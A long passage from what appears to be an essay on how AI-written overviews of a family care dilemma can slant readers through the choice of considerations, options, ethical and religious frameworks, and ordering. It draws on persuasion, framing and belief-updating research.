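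Some computer models of the theory score every argument for an option as +1 and every argument against it as −1. By this rough measure, Ruth starts at +1, with two reasons for the move (the night walks and her exhaustion) and one against it (the promise). Overview A adds three new reasons for the move and one against, taking her to +3. Overview B adds four against and one for, taking her to −2. Her reasons are not equally strong, so the totals mean little in themselves, but they show how two overviews could shift the same person's view in opposite directions without telling her anything false.

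The main rival theory was that people shift because they compare themselves with the rest of the group. If a group is evenly split into two camps, comparison should move the camps apart, whereas arguments should move them closer, because each camp hears arguments it lacked. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments on such groups, with 455 undergraduates, in which the camps moved strongly towards each other. They moved less on popular topics, as expected if people had already heard most of the arguments.

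Burnstein and Vinokur concluded that arguments alone are enough to explain the shifts. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* answers an objection from Sanders and Baron, who thought that comparison with others supplied the motive to shift and arguments only made the shift easier. The dispute matters less for Ruth, who is reading alone on her phone and has no group to compare herself with unless the overview tells her what most families do.

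Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, found that both the number and the persuasiveness of arguments moved opinion. They also found that the version of the theory in which people average the strength of arguments was incomplete, because it implies that a fourth argument as good as the first three would change nothing. So an overview that gives five reasons for an option and two against it probably tilts readers toward it, even if all seven are equally good.

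*Knowledge through social networks* points out that people who shift after hearing new arguments may be responding rationally, so the problem lies in the sample of arguments they heard. Organisers can change that sample. *Deliberative Distortions?*, a study of organised deliberation, found no routine or strong polarisation, and the slight pattern it did find depended partly on how the organisers designed the event.

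### An AI summary that picks one side

The most direct evidence on selection by AI comes from search engines. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed each of 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results. The public health topics were raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Every page had 12 results in random order, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

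About 400 people saw only the results. Everyone else also saw a summary of around 100 words, which OpenAI's GPT-4o had written from the same results under instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. Because the summary contained nothing that wasn't elsewhere on the page, it could influence people only by selecting and presenting that material, and by looking like an answer.

Participants then rated the product or practice on three six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about the benefits rated it 0.38 points higher (d = 0.25) and those who read about the harms rated it 0.40 points lower (d = 0.27). The gap between the two groups was about half a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the benefits summary would be more favourable than a randomly chosen reader of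 the harms summary about 64% of the time. Whether the summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page mattered less.

The effects on intentions were smaller and less consistent. The harms summary moved intentions (d = 0.21) and policy views (d = 0.23) in the expected direction, but the benefits summary had no clear effect on either. Participants found the harms summary more useful but trusted the two about equally.

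Summaries of benefits changed attitudes more among people who knew less about the issue or trusted AI more. Xu and colleagues asked about knowledge and trust after participants had read the page, so the summary may have affected the answers. Still, the finding about knowledge fits the fault-tree results, since readers who know little about an issue can supply few of the considerations a summary leaves out.

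The effect on Ruth would not necessarily be d = 0.25. The participants hadn't asked the question, they couldn't click on the results, and most finished the whole study in about five minutes. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted. A view on raw milk is also partly a factual belief, whereas Ruth has to decide what she owes her father. On the other hand, participants could see the missing side on the same page, while Ruth would have to look for it.

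Xu and colleagues didn't include a summary that covered both benefits and harms, so their study can't show whether naming both sides would have removed the effect.

### Does naming both sides cancel the effect?

In 2007, Chong and Druckman tested competing frames on a plan to manage urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They found that competition changed the influence of frames without eliminating it. Two frames of similar strength can roughly offset each other, but a weak one does little against a strong one.

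Both of Ruth's overviews technically mention both sides. Overview A has a sentence about guilt, and Overview B mentions that care homes have staff at night. But a reader who already fears a third night walk is unlikely to give much weight to "some relatives do feel guilty". An overview that gives one side's best reasons and the other side's weakest is slanted, but it will pass a quick check for balance. A better check is to ask people who hold each view whether the overview includes the reason they find most convincing.

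Framing has limits even without competing frames. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2022) pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. That is somewhat reassuring, but politics may be a poor guide here, because voting depends on long habit and Ruth has to make a single decision about a place that is available now.

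Even if an overview gives equally good reasons for both sides, it won't affect all readers alike. Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, had 1,078 people in Germany read seven arguments for and seven against one way of generating electricity, such as coal or offshore wind. Participants rated the arguments that matched their existing view as more persuasive.

This bias works against another effect of balanced material, which is that people hear reasons they hadn't considered. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Ruth's brother wants their father to stay at home. He has four reasons for this and one against, so 80% of his reasons point the same way. Then he reads an overview with four new reasons on each side:

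- If he accepts two from each side, he has six for and three against, and his share falls to 67%.
- If he accepts four for and one against, he has eight for and two against, and his share stays at 80%.
- If he accepts four for and none against, his share rises to 89%.

So a balanced overview makes a reader more moderate only if his bias is mild enough. Banisch and Shamon's model has a similar tipping point. They estimate that readers' bias was below it for gas and biomass, and above it for coal, wind and solar power. Earlier studies disagree about whether balanced arguments make people more extreme, and the original analysis of this experiment found no evidence that they did. The bias seems well established, but its effect on people's final views is much less certain.

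Balance should work best for undecided readers like Ruth. The chatbot should not respond to her brother's bias by giving him extra reasons for the side he dislikes. It would have to guess his view first, and he would probably object if he found out.

### Who appears in the overview

Most considerations are about somebody, so choosing them also means choosing which people to include. In Overview A, Ruth's father wanders off at night and needs washing, while Ruth has her own health to protect. In Overview B, he made a request and can no longer speak up for himself, and Ruth is tired. Neither overview mentions what he seems to enjoy or fear now, Ruth's brother, or a driver who might come across her father on a dark road.

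People tend to help a particular person more readily than an anonymous group, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic let people donate part of a five-dollar payment to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

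Later evidence for the effect is much weaker. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 studies in 2016 and found an average correlation of only 0.05, or a d of about 0.1. A 2023 replication of the 2007 work, with about 1,000 people, found no support for the effect. These studies also concern gifts to strangers. Ruth can already picture everyone in her own dilemma, so calling her father by his name is unlikely to change much.

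Leaving someone out altogether is probably the bigger risk, for the reasons that apply to any missing branch. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly for family dilemmas, so the claim rests on analogy. The writer can still easily guard against the risk by listing everyone the decision affects and checking that the text includes at least one interest for each main person. The writer should check feelings in the same way. If the overview says that the father may be frightened in a strange room, it should also say that Ruth is frightened of what might happen at night, assuming both are true.

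### Which options the reader sees

Ruth asked whether she should move her father, which sounds like a yes-or-no question. An overview that keeps this wording sorts everything into for and against, which leaves no place for an option like a month's trial stay.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, measured the effect of adding options to moral dilemmas. They collected 307 two-option dilemmas, some from film plots and the rest about situations an AI system might face, and added two options to each. One was a compromise, which had to preserve at least one important aim from each side. The other reframed the conflict by bringing in a new principle, an unmentioned person, or a different timescale or institution. For Ruth, the trial month would be a compromise. Asking her brother to take two nights a week would be a reframing, because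 the question didn't mention him.

Five people judged each dilemma with all four options, and the researchers took the majority choice. One of the two added options won about 60% of the time, whether a person or GPT-5 had written them, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. Nearly all of the excess came from the compromises, which won 35% to 38% of the time against 25% by chance. The reframed options did no better than chance. Still, most of the choices went to an added option, which people shown only the original two couldn't have chosen.

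Choi and colleagues cite two similar earlier findings. In Ricardo Guzmán and colleagues' study of a war dilemma, 71% of 1,745 people chose an intermediate option in at least one version. Ezio Di Nucci found that people were much less willing to sacrifice someone else in a trolley problem when they could also sacrifice themselves. So an added option can change how people see the original ones, even if they never choose it.

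One exception was the film-based dilemmas about safety and security, where neither added option attracted many choices. Choi and colleagues suggest that people want something decisive when lives are at risk. If the night walks feel like an emergency to Ruth, she may pay little attention to the trial month, but that isn't a reason to omit it.

A writer who uses AI to find extra options should check that they exist. A trial month, for example, won't help Ruth if the home only takes permanent residents. The 15 language models in the study chose the added options 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. The two groups had different dilemmas, so authorship may not be the whole cause, but the gap suggests that models favour options that sound like their own. Reviewers also generally preferred the model-written options, though those were less practical than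 the human ones.

Adding options also influences readers. In 1989 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson showed that a product gains buyers when it becomes the middle choice in a range. If an overview offers "carry on exactly as you are", "try a month" and "move him permanently", trying a month looks sensible partly because it falls between two more extreme options. The writer can't avoid having some middle option, but can leave out any that are there only to make another look good. In this example, the writer should leave out "carry on exactly as you are", since nobody would recommend it.

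### Twelve considerations for Ruth

To know what an overview has left out, you need a reference set, a list of considerations to compare it with. According to persuasive arguments theory, any one person, such as a nurse, holds only a sample of the arguments that exist, and the same is true of a website or chatbot. A list from a single source will therefore have the same gaps as that source. A list from the chatbot that wrote the overview is especially weak, because the chatbot is likely to leave out the same considerations again.

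A better way is to ask several sources who would notice different gaps, write down every distinct reason, and merge the duplicates. The reference set below for Ruth's question is invented, and a real one would need interviews.

| | Consideration | Favours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He has gone out alone at night twice | Move | Ruth's message |
| 2 | She is exhausted and could fall ill or make mistakes | Move | Ruth's message |
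| 3 | She promised, when he still understood what he was asking | Home | Ruth's message |
| 4 | Trained carers can meet needs that will grow | Move | Dementia nurse |
| 5 | A move can leave him confused and distressed | Home | Dementia nurse |
| 6 | Alarms, night sitters and respite stays could make home safer | Home | Social worker |
| 7 | What he seems to want and enjoy now | Either | People who see him weekly |
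| 8 | Neither of them knew how the illness would go when she promised | Move | Families who moved a parent |
| 9 | She could visit as his daughter instead of his carer | Move | Families who moved a parent |
| 10 | A permanent move is hard to undo | Home | Families who kept a parent at home |
| 11 | What each option costs, and who pays | Either | Social worker |
| 12 | The effect on her brother and other relatives | Either | Her brother |

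Overview A mentions only the five of the twelve considerations that favour the move. Overview B mentions all four that favour home and touches on two others. Neither mentions any of the three that could point either way.

The list still depends on judgment, such as the decision to treat 3 and 8 as separate considerations. Merging them would change the count for each side. With different sources, the list might also have included a religious duty to one's parents, which underlies the promise in some families.

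### Choosing eight

Suppose there is room for eight. Ranking all twelve by importance would only bring the writer's own view of the dilemma back in. It is safer to fill the places in stages, with a reason for each stage that the writer could give Ruth if she asked:

1. State the options first, in a sentence that doesn't use up any of the eight places. For Ruth these are a permanent move, a trial month if the home allows it, and staying at home with more help.
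2. Keep anything that concerns serious danger or can't easily be reversed. That gives 1 and 10.
3. Keep anything that makes an option possible and that the reader may not know about. That gives 6.
4. Keep what the reader raised herself, because leaving it out would suggest that it doesn't matter. That adds 2 and 3.
5. Check that each main person has an interest in the text. The father's present wishes are missing, so add 7.
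6. Ask a few people who would move him, and a few who would keep him at home, which remaining reason they would miss most. Suppose they name 4 and 5.

The eight considerations are now 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10. Three favour the move, four favour home and one could go either way. Replacing 10 with 8 to even up the numbers would make it four to three in favour of the move, and would hide from Ruth that a permanent move is hard to undo. It is better to add 8 to the sentence about the promise, as the usual reply to it, by saying that she made the promise before either of them knew how the illness would go and that people disagree about how far it still binds her. This adds half a sentence, and the promise no longer goes unanswered as it does in Overview B.

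This procedure still requires judgment. Steps 2 and 3 depend on what counts as serious and on what Ruth is likely to know, and the people in step 6 might be unusual. But the steps don't refer to which option is better, so a writer can apply them unchanged to the version of the story in which her father asked to go into a home. If the writer then leaves out his request, or stops considering what can't be undone, they are misapplying the procedure.

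Three considerations remain: her time with him as a daughter, the cost, and the effect on her brother. The fault-tree results suggest naming them instead of writing that other factors may apply. The sentence "Cost, your brother's situation and the time you would have with your father matter too" takes one line and gives Ruth three things to ask about.

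## Choosing the ethical and religious frameworks

Ruth's reference set lists twelve considerations but doesn't explain why any of them matters. An ethical framework gives a reason, because it is a general way of deciding what is right, such as weighing outcomes, following duties or living by a religious tradition. When a writer names a framework, the reader learns which features of the case count.

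*Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a study of how consistently language models reason about morality, compares three frameworks that judge the same lie by different facts about it. Utilitarians judge an act by overall happiness, so they would lie if it prevented harm and left people better off. Deontologists ask what the moral rules allow. Virtue ethicists start from good character and might weigh honesty against protecting others.

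### Ruth's question in five frameworks

| Framework | Main question | What comes forward | What recedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Which option leaves everyone affected best off? | The night walks, Ruth's exhaustion, her father's distress after a move, a driver on a dark road | The promise, except for the effects of breaking it |
| Duties | What does she owe him, whatever the results? | The promise, his right to a say in his own life, her duty to keep him safe | The cost of each option |
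| Character | What would a loyal, honest and sensible daughter do? | Her motives, and the point where devotion becomes self-punishment | Small differences in the likely results |
| Care | What do these two people need from each other now? | What he enjoys and fears, her time with him as a daughter, who looks after Ruth | What would be right for any family |
| A religious tradition (here, Jewish law) | What do its texts and teachers ask of a child? | The commandment to honour one's parents, and rulings about parents who have lost their reason | What most families choose |

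None of the five frameworks settles the question for Ruth on its own. Weighing outcomes favours the move if another night walk is likely and her father would settle quickly, but it favours home if a night sitter would solve the problem. Her duties conflict too, since she owes it to him both to keep her promise and to keep him safe at night.

Religious traditions also disagree internally. Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish legal scholar, ruled that a child should try to bear with a parent who has lost his reason. If that becomes impossible, the child may leave and appoint others to look after the parent properly. His critic Abraham ben David rejected the ruling, asking who would watch over the parent if the child left. An overview that told Ruth either "Judaism requires you to care for him yourself" or the opposite would therefore be wrong.

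Even so, the choice of framework can slant an overview even when every sentence in it is true. Overview A mostly discusses outcomes, and its one sentence about the promise explains why she might not have to keep it. Overview B opens with a duty.

### What the usual three leave out

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the best-known division of ethics is into outcomes, duties and character. If an overview uses only these three, readers will tend to treat the list as complete, as the students with the shortened fault tree did.

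An overview can easily miss that this man is Ruth's own father. A utilitarian counts his welfare as much as a stranger's, and a Kantian looks for principles that anyone could follow. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), which tested language models on trolley problems under ten ethical framings, included family loyalty because real choices often involve special obligations to loved ones. The usual three frameworks can account for such obligations, since loyalty is a virtue and the philosopher W. D. Ross counted gratitude among our basic duties. But a two-sentence summary of Kant or Bentham seldom mentions these obligations. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses a wider list, including Ross's pluralism and the care ethics of the psychologist Carol Gilligan.

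The overview also leaves out the question of what people can justify to one another. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. His theory, called contractualism, gives special weight to the strongest complaint that any one person could make. Under this theory, Ruth would compare the complaint her father could make if she moves him with the complaint she could make if she has to carry on alone.

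A longer list raises the problem of how much space to give each framework. *Justice After Identity* (2026) asks whether designers should weight moral traditions by population, vulnerability, expertise, historical exclusion or simple equality, and concludes that there is "no neutral answer". That seems right for a model that serves a whole country. The writer of an overview for one person can avoid much of the problem by using the frameworks to find considerations instead of giving each its own paragraph. For Ruth, the five frameworks add a consideration missing from the twelve, what kind of daughter she wants to have been when she looks back. Whether to include it then depends on the same steps as for every other consideration.

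### Which frameworks current models use

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, studied which frameworks models use when nobody specifies one. They gave 1,200 short moral scenarios to GPT-5 and two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The models had to reason in four steps, and another model then divided 100 points among five frameworks for each step. These frameworks scored highest on average:

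| Step | GPT-5 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the issue | Duties (27) | Character (25) | Duties (24) |
| Consider intentions and context | Duties (24) | Character (27) | Character (26) |
| Look from several perspectives | Outcomes (28) | Outcomes (28) | Outcomes (29) |
| Reach a judgment | Duties (28) | Character (25) | Outcomes (25) |

An even split would give each framework 20 points, so these leads are small. The models also changed their leading framework in more than half of the transitions between steps, and kept the same one throughout only about one in six chains of reasoning. All three models turned to outcomes at the third step, but Huang and colleagues concede that the instruction to consider "multiple perspectives" may have prompted the models to weigh costs and benefits.

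A study like this can detect only the frameworks on its list. Huang and colleagues took their list from *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning for which 53 philosophy experts wrote the grading criteria. The list includes neither care nor religion. When they repeated the scoring with a list that included care, care did not come first at any step for any model, but it came second at five of the twelve.

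A pilot study with six OpenAI models gave very different results. Its scoring instructions described contractualism as putting relationships, empathy and vulnerable people first, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge is closer to care ethics than to Scanlon's theory. Under this description, contractualism led the final step in 35.5% of cases, duties in 34.6% and outcomes in 11.1%. It is therefore hard to say whether models neglect care, because the result depends heavily on how the scorer defines care.

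Other studies also disagree about which framework models favour. *MoReBench* found that models favoured Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's deontology. But in *MoralReason* (2025), a small Qwen model leaned strongly towards virtue ethics, with an alignment score of 0.586, compared with 0.207 each for utilitarianism and deontology.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, compared the considerations that 11 newer models and philosophers listed for 100 dilemmas. Among the considerations that only one side listed, the models had almost as many about consequences as the philosophers (878 against 917), more about duties, rights and autonomy (397 against 237), and slightly fewer about relationships and trust (57 against 75). Zhu and Lazar chose the dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have most to add, so the small gap on relationships could easily disappear in a different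 sample.

When three leading models listed what a good analysis should contain, the lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. The models' ordinary written answers scored only 68% to 72% against the same criteria. This suggests that writers who draft with a chatbot should ask for a list of considerations before asking for any prose.

### Chatbots that argue from one framework

If a chatbot always reasoned from the same framework, its users might start to reason that way too. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that argued from duties and one from outcomes.

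In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, in about 50 exchanges each, and judged them all again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without a chatbot.

Each of the 20 dilemmas asked whether a harmful act was appropriate. People may accept harm for the greater good or because they don't much mind it, and counting how often they accept it would mix up the two. Process dissociation, which the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, separates these reasons by using two kinds of dilemma. In ten, the harm brings a larger benefit, so outcomes and duties conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so outcomes and duties both count against it.

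Conway and Gawronski assume that a person decides by outcomes with probability U. When she doesn't, she rejects the harm on principle with probability D. This gives two equations:

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{agreement}) = U + (1-U)D$$

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{conflict}) = (1-U)D$$

U is the share of agreement dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm minus the share of conflict dilemmas in which they reject it. D is the conflict share divided by 1 − U. Suppose Anna rejects the harm in nine of the ten agreement dilemmas and five of the ten conflict dilemmas. Her U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her D is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. Ben rejects it in five of each, so his U is 0 and his D is 0.5. Anna and Ben accept harm equally often when outcomes and duties conflict, but Anna cares more about both.

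Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the duty chatbot had higher duty scores (d = 0.90) and lower outcome scores (d = 0.98) than people who had talked to the outcome chatbot. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the duty group would have a higher duty score than a randomly chosen person from the outcome group about 74% of the time at first and 65% of the time after two weeks. For comparison, readers of the opposed AI search summaries on public health differed by about half a standard deviation.

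Lyu and colleagues conclude that people internalised the arguments, and that the effect on duty scores faded while the effect on outcome scores held steady. The data do not establish either conclusion. People discussed the same 20 dilemmas that were later used to measure their views, so some may have remembered their answers. The duty group's duty score fell by 0.23 and the outcome group's outcome score fell by 0.16. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are too similar to show that one effect lasts longer.

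The second study added a group who judged the dilemmas without a chatbot, which the first had lacked. The 274 participants, all American, gave these results:

| Compared with no chatbot | Duty score | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|
| Duty chatbot | d = 0.77 | d = −0.75 |
| Outcome chatbot | d = −0.10 (not significant) | d = 0.67 |

Participants then rated 11 proposed policies that neither chatbot had discussed, such as legal euthanasia, a ban on private guns and the use of torture on terrorists. By raising duty scores, the duty chatbot lowered agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The largest drop was for abortion freedom, about half a point on a seven-point scale. The outcome chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind. Lyu and colleagues attribute the pattern to omission bias, the human preference for harm by inaction over harm by action, because voting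 for a new policy, unlike leaving things alone, is an action.

These policy results are indirect effects, which combine the chatbot's effect on duty scores with the link between duty scores and policy views, and that link is only a correlation. All 11 policies were also described as new, so the study can't separate a stronger sense of duty from a stronger preference for the status quo. If Lyu and colleagues are right about omission bias, though, a duty-heavy overview could push Ruth towards home both through the promise and because staying at home changes nothing.

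The study shows what one-sided exposure can do, since each chatbot argued for a single framework through 20 dilemmas and answered people's objections. Ruth would instead read a few paragraphs of an overview that should draw on several frameworks, and competing reasons of similar strength can roughly offset each other. The duty score also measures reluctance to cause harm, which *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) links to quick emotional reactions. Ruth's duty is to keep a promise, and the dilemmas may measure that kind of duty poorly.

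### When religion goes unmentioned

Neither of the lists that Huang and colleagues used includes religion. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) looked for it directly. The paper uses "omissive bias" to mean a system's regular failure to mention a relevant perspective, which is unrelated to omission bias.

In one study, 27 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, answered 150 everyday ethical questions. The questions covered matters such as forgiveness or saving a marriage after infidelity, and didn't mention religion directly. Another model scored each answer 1 if it referred to any religious idea, practice or leader, and 0 if it didn't. The mean score was 0.084, so about one answer in 12 referred to religion.

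Wingate and colleagues asked 1,125 American adults to each rate ten questions on whether they expected the answer to refer to religion. The average response was "maybe." Participants who were more religious gave higher ratings, but even non-religious participants gave moderate ones.

The 0.084 average is less informative than it looks. Wingate and colleagues began with 343 questions and kept the 150 where the models fell furthest short of what people expected, which lowered the average. Most of the 343 had already passed a filter that kept questions only if a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. The filter therefore assumed part of what the survey was meant to test. Of the final 150 questions, 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials, compared with 15 from Jewish, Protestant and Catholic sources together.

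They also asked each model each question only once, because informal trials had suggested that repeating it made no difference. Asking only once matters little for the overall mean but a lot for the details. The theme of grief has only ten questions, so one different answer would move a model's score on it by 0.1, more than the overall mean.

The paper's results and discussion contradict each other on which themes lead models to mention religion. In the results, models mention religion more often for grief and happiness, and less often for personal ethics and the meaning of life. In the discussion, grief and happiness are among the themes where models mention it least. The paper's headline claim, that models treat religion as a topic for abstract questions and neglect it in practical ones, fits only the discussion. Brown (2026) repeated this for a general audience in *Is AI really neutral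 about religion?*, but the claim needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

The scoring has problems too. One answer that Wingate and colleagues present as silent on religion advises the user to consider seeing a "spiritual advisor", which arguably counts as a religious leader under their own rule. The survey asked what people would expect in a conversation between two ordinary people, not whether they would want a chatbot to mention religion. Respondents often expected religion in an answer to "How old is the universe?", though many readers would be satisfied with "13.8 billion years".

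The modest finding that remains is that models seldom raise religion on questions where many Americans think it might come up. Wingate and colleagues suggest this may be a side effect of training that favours secular and therapeutic advice, and they don't interpret it as hostility to religion. The omission could still matter to Ruth if her promise has a religious basis she hasn't put into words.

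### Naming the framework or just giving the reason

A writer can tell Ruth that "a Kantian would keep the promise", or that "some people think a promise binds you even when keeping it has become hard". The second version is usually better because it is easier to understand and avoids a claim that Kantians might dispute, since some would say the promise never covered an illness this severe.

Labels also carry associations. *Incoherent by Design?* links utilitarianism to "cold reasoning" and virtue ethics to emotion, and a reader who makes the same associations would hardly see the two as equals. Organising the overview by framework also risks repetition. The night walks belong under outcomes, duties and care, so Ruth could read about them three times in an overview that seemed to treat every framework fairly.

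The best argument for labels is that they make a one-sided overview easier to spot. Lyu and colleagues worry about "moral engineering", in which designers shape users' moral views without the users noticing. A reader who sees "utilitarian" in every answer can at least ask for another approach. The writer can keep most of that benefit by giving the reasons in plain words and naming the frameworks if the reader asks.

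Religious reasons are an exception. "You should honour your parents" is ordinary advice, but as a commandment its authority depends on its source, so the writer should name the tradition.

### Including religion or asking first

An overview can mention religion by suggesting a religious source of help, such as a hospital chaplain, or by giving a religious reason. Wingate and colleagues score the two alike. The suggestion takes half a sentence and suits most readers, provided the overview lists the chaplain alongside other people to talk to. A religious reason needs more care, because the writer has to know which religion to draw on.

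Readers differ widely in what they want. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, describes people who use chatbots as spiritual guides and others who doubt that AI should shape religious beliefs at all. Regular worshippers are more likely than others to ask chatbots for moral advice, so leaving religion out by default would fail many of the people who ask.

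Asking first has its own costs. Ruth is tired, and "Are you religious?" is an odd thing to read before any help arrives. It also asks her for sensitive information that the chatbot may store. A better compromise is to answer first and offer more at the end, in words like these:

> Some families also see looking after a parent as a religious duty. If yours does and you tell me which tradition, I can explain how its teachers have answered questions like this, including where they disagree.

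Including disagreement is the hardest part of the promise to keep. Brown describes hyder.ai, a chatbot built on Shia Muslim sources, which aims to separate established teaching from matters where scholars legitimately differ. Its builders still have to decide which sources and authorities to rely on. General chatbots have a related problem. They have responded more warmly to people joining some faiths than to people leaving them. If Ruth takes up the offer, the writer should have someone who teaches in her tradition check the answer, because a second chatbot may well have the same gaps.

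## Putting the considerations in order

The writer now has eight considerations for Ruth, plus the half-sentence that answers the promise, and has to put one of them first. Psychologists have found that people sometimes give extra weight to what comes first and sometimes to what comes last, so even a complete and accurate list can favor one side.

In the textbook example of primacy, which *Learning about causal relations that change over time* recounts, people think better of someone when a description lists good traits before bad ones than when the order is reversed. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* reports a recency effect. Participants watched beads come out of a hidden box and, after each bead, estimated which box it was. When two sequences of eight beads were mirror images, the estimates favoured whichever box the later beads suggested.

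### When the last argument weighs more

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tried to account for both patterns in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a current belief and adjusts it as each new item arrives:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[\,s(x_k) - R\,]$$

S_k is the belief after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1. The strength of the item is s(x_k), R is the reference point that the person compares it with, and w_k is the weight she gives it. If she only asks whether each item counts for or against, R is 0 and strengths run from −1 to +1. The weight then depends on what she already believes:

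$$\text{against: } S_k = S_{k-1} + \alpha\, S_{k-1}\, s(x_k)$$

$$\text{for: } S_k = S_{k-1} + \beta\,(1 - S_{k-1})\, s(x_k)$$

The constants α and β, between 0 and 1, measure a reader's sensitivity to arguments against and for a claim, respectively. An argument against the claim removes a share of her current belief, and an argument for it removes a share of her remaining doubt. So the same objection lowers a confident reader's belief more than a doubtful reader's. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues set out to investigate this prediction in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*.

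S is how strongly Ruth favours the move. Using the model this way extends it a little, since most tests of it concern beliefs about facts. Her S starts at 0.5, and she reads one argument for the move and one against, each of strength 0.6, with both constants set to 1.

| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
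| Against, then for | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The same two arguments leave her leaning towards home in one order and towards the move in the other. In both rows she ends up favouring the side argued last, because the first argument pushes her belief the other way and so leaves the last one more room to shift it. Algebra shows that the gap between the two final beliefs is αβ times the product of the two strengths, whatever her starting belief. Here it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If she were half as sensitive to both kinds of argument, the gap would shrink to 0.09.

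The formula also implies that order makes no difference when every item points the same way, as *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) explains for auditors. Two arguments for the move each remove a fixed share of Ruth's doubt, so their order doesn't matter. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model and found a recency effect with conflicting items that was larger when the items differed more in value, roughly as the multiplication predicts.

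Practice may reduce order effects, though the studies disagree and Ruth doesn't get any practice anyway. In *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000) had 140 students play a naval officer judging whether an approaching aircraft was friendly. Before any training, the students put the chance at 41.9 out of 100 when the reassuring clue came first and the worrying one second, and at 50.8 when the order was reversed. By the third block of practice, with feedback on each aircraft's true identity, the difference had disappeared. But in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996) had found that 40 students still clearly gave more weight to the later clue after 50 practice rounds of a similar task, and *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) reports the result in its title.

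The average effect of order can also hide differences between readers. In an experiment on revising probabilities, Sarnoff found that order affected only a quarter to a third of participants, who overreacted to the latest signal when it conflicted with what they already believed. If moral arguments work similarly, bad ordering in an overview would have little effect on most readers but would sway a minority considerably.

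A weak argument near the end can reduce support for the side it was meant to help. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes a variant of the model, due to McKenzie and colleagues, in which R is the least strength a person will accept in an argument, and anything weaker counts against its own side. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ruth's support for keeping her father at home is 0.5 and she expects a decent reason for it to have a strength of at least 0.3. She then reads that "some relatives do feel guilty after a move", which she rates at 0.1. With a weight of 0.5, her support for home changes by 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −0.1 and falls to 0.4. In experiments on two-sided disputes, a weak case for one side did often raise confidence in the other, and more so after a strong opening case. Overview A puts the guilt sentence after five reasons for moving him, so its one concession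 to the other side may lower support for keeping him at home.

### When the first argument weighs more

The arithmetic so far assumes that the reader updates after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn predict primacy in two other situations. In the first, someone reads a short series of simple items and forms a judgment only at the end. She then makes a single adjustment:

$$S_k = S_0 + w_k\,[\,s(x_1, \dots, x_k) - R\,]$$

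If a reader has no prior view, the first item tends to become her starting point, S₀, and the single adjustment she then makes for all the other items is usually too small.

The other situation is a long series, which in their review of earlier experiments meant 17 items or more. People tire, and their sensitivity to new items falls. In the worked example, if the constants stay at 1 for the first argument and drop to c for the second, for-then-against ends at 0.8 − 0.48c and against-then-for at 0.2 + 0.48c. The two are equal when c is 0.625, so the first argument has more influence on the final judgement if sensitivity to the second is less than five-eighths of sensitivity to the first. At c = 0.3 the endings are 0.66 and 0.34, almost the reverse of the earlier result.

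When the material is complicated, the prediction shifts back towards recency, because people who can't hold all of it in mind work through it step by step, even if they only have to answer once.

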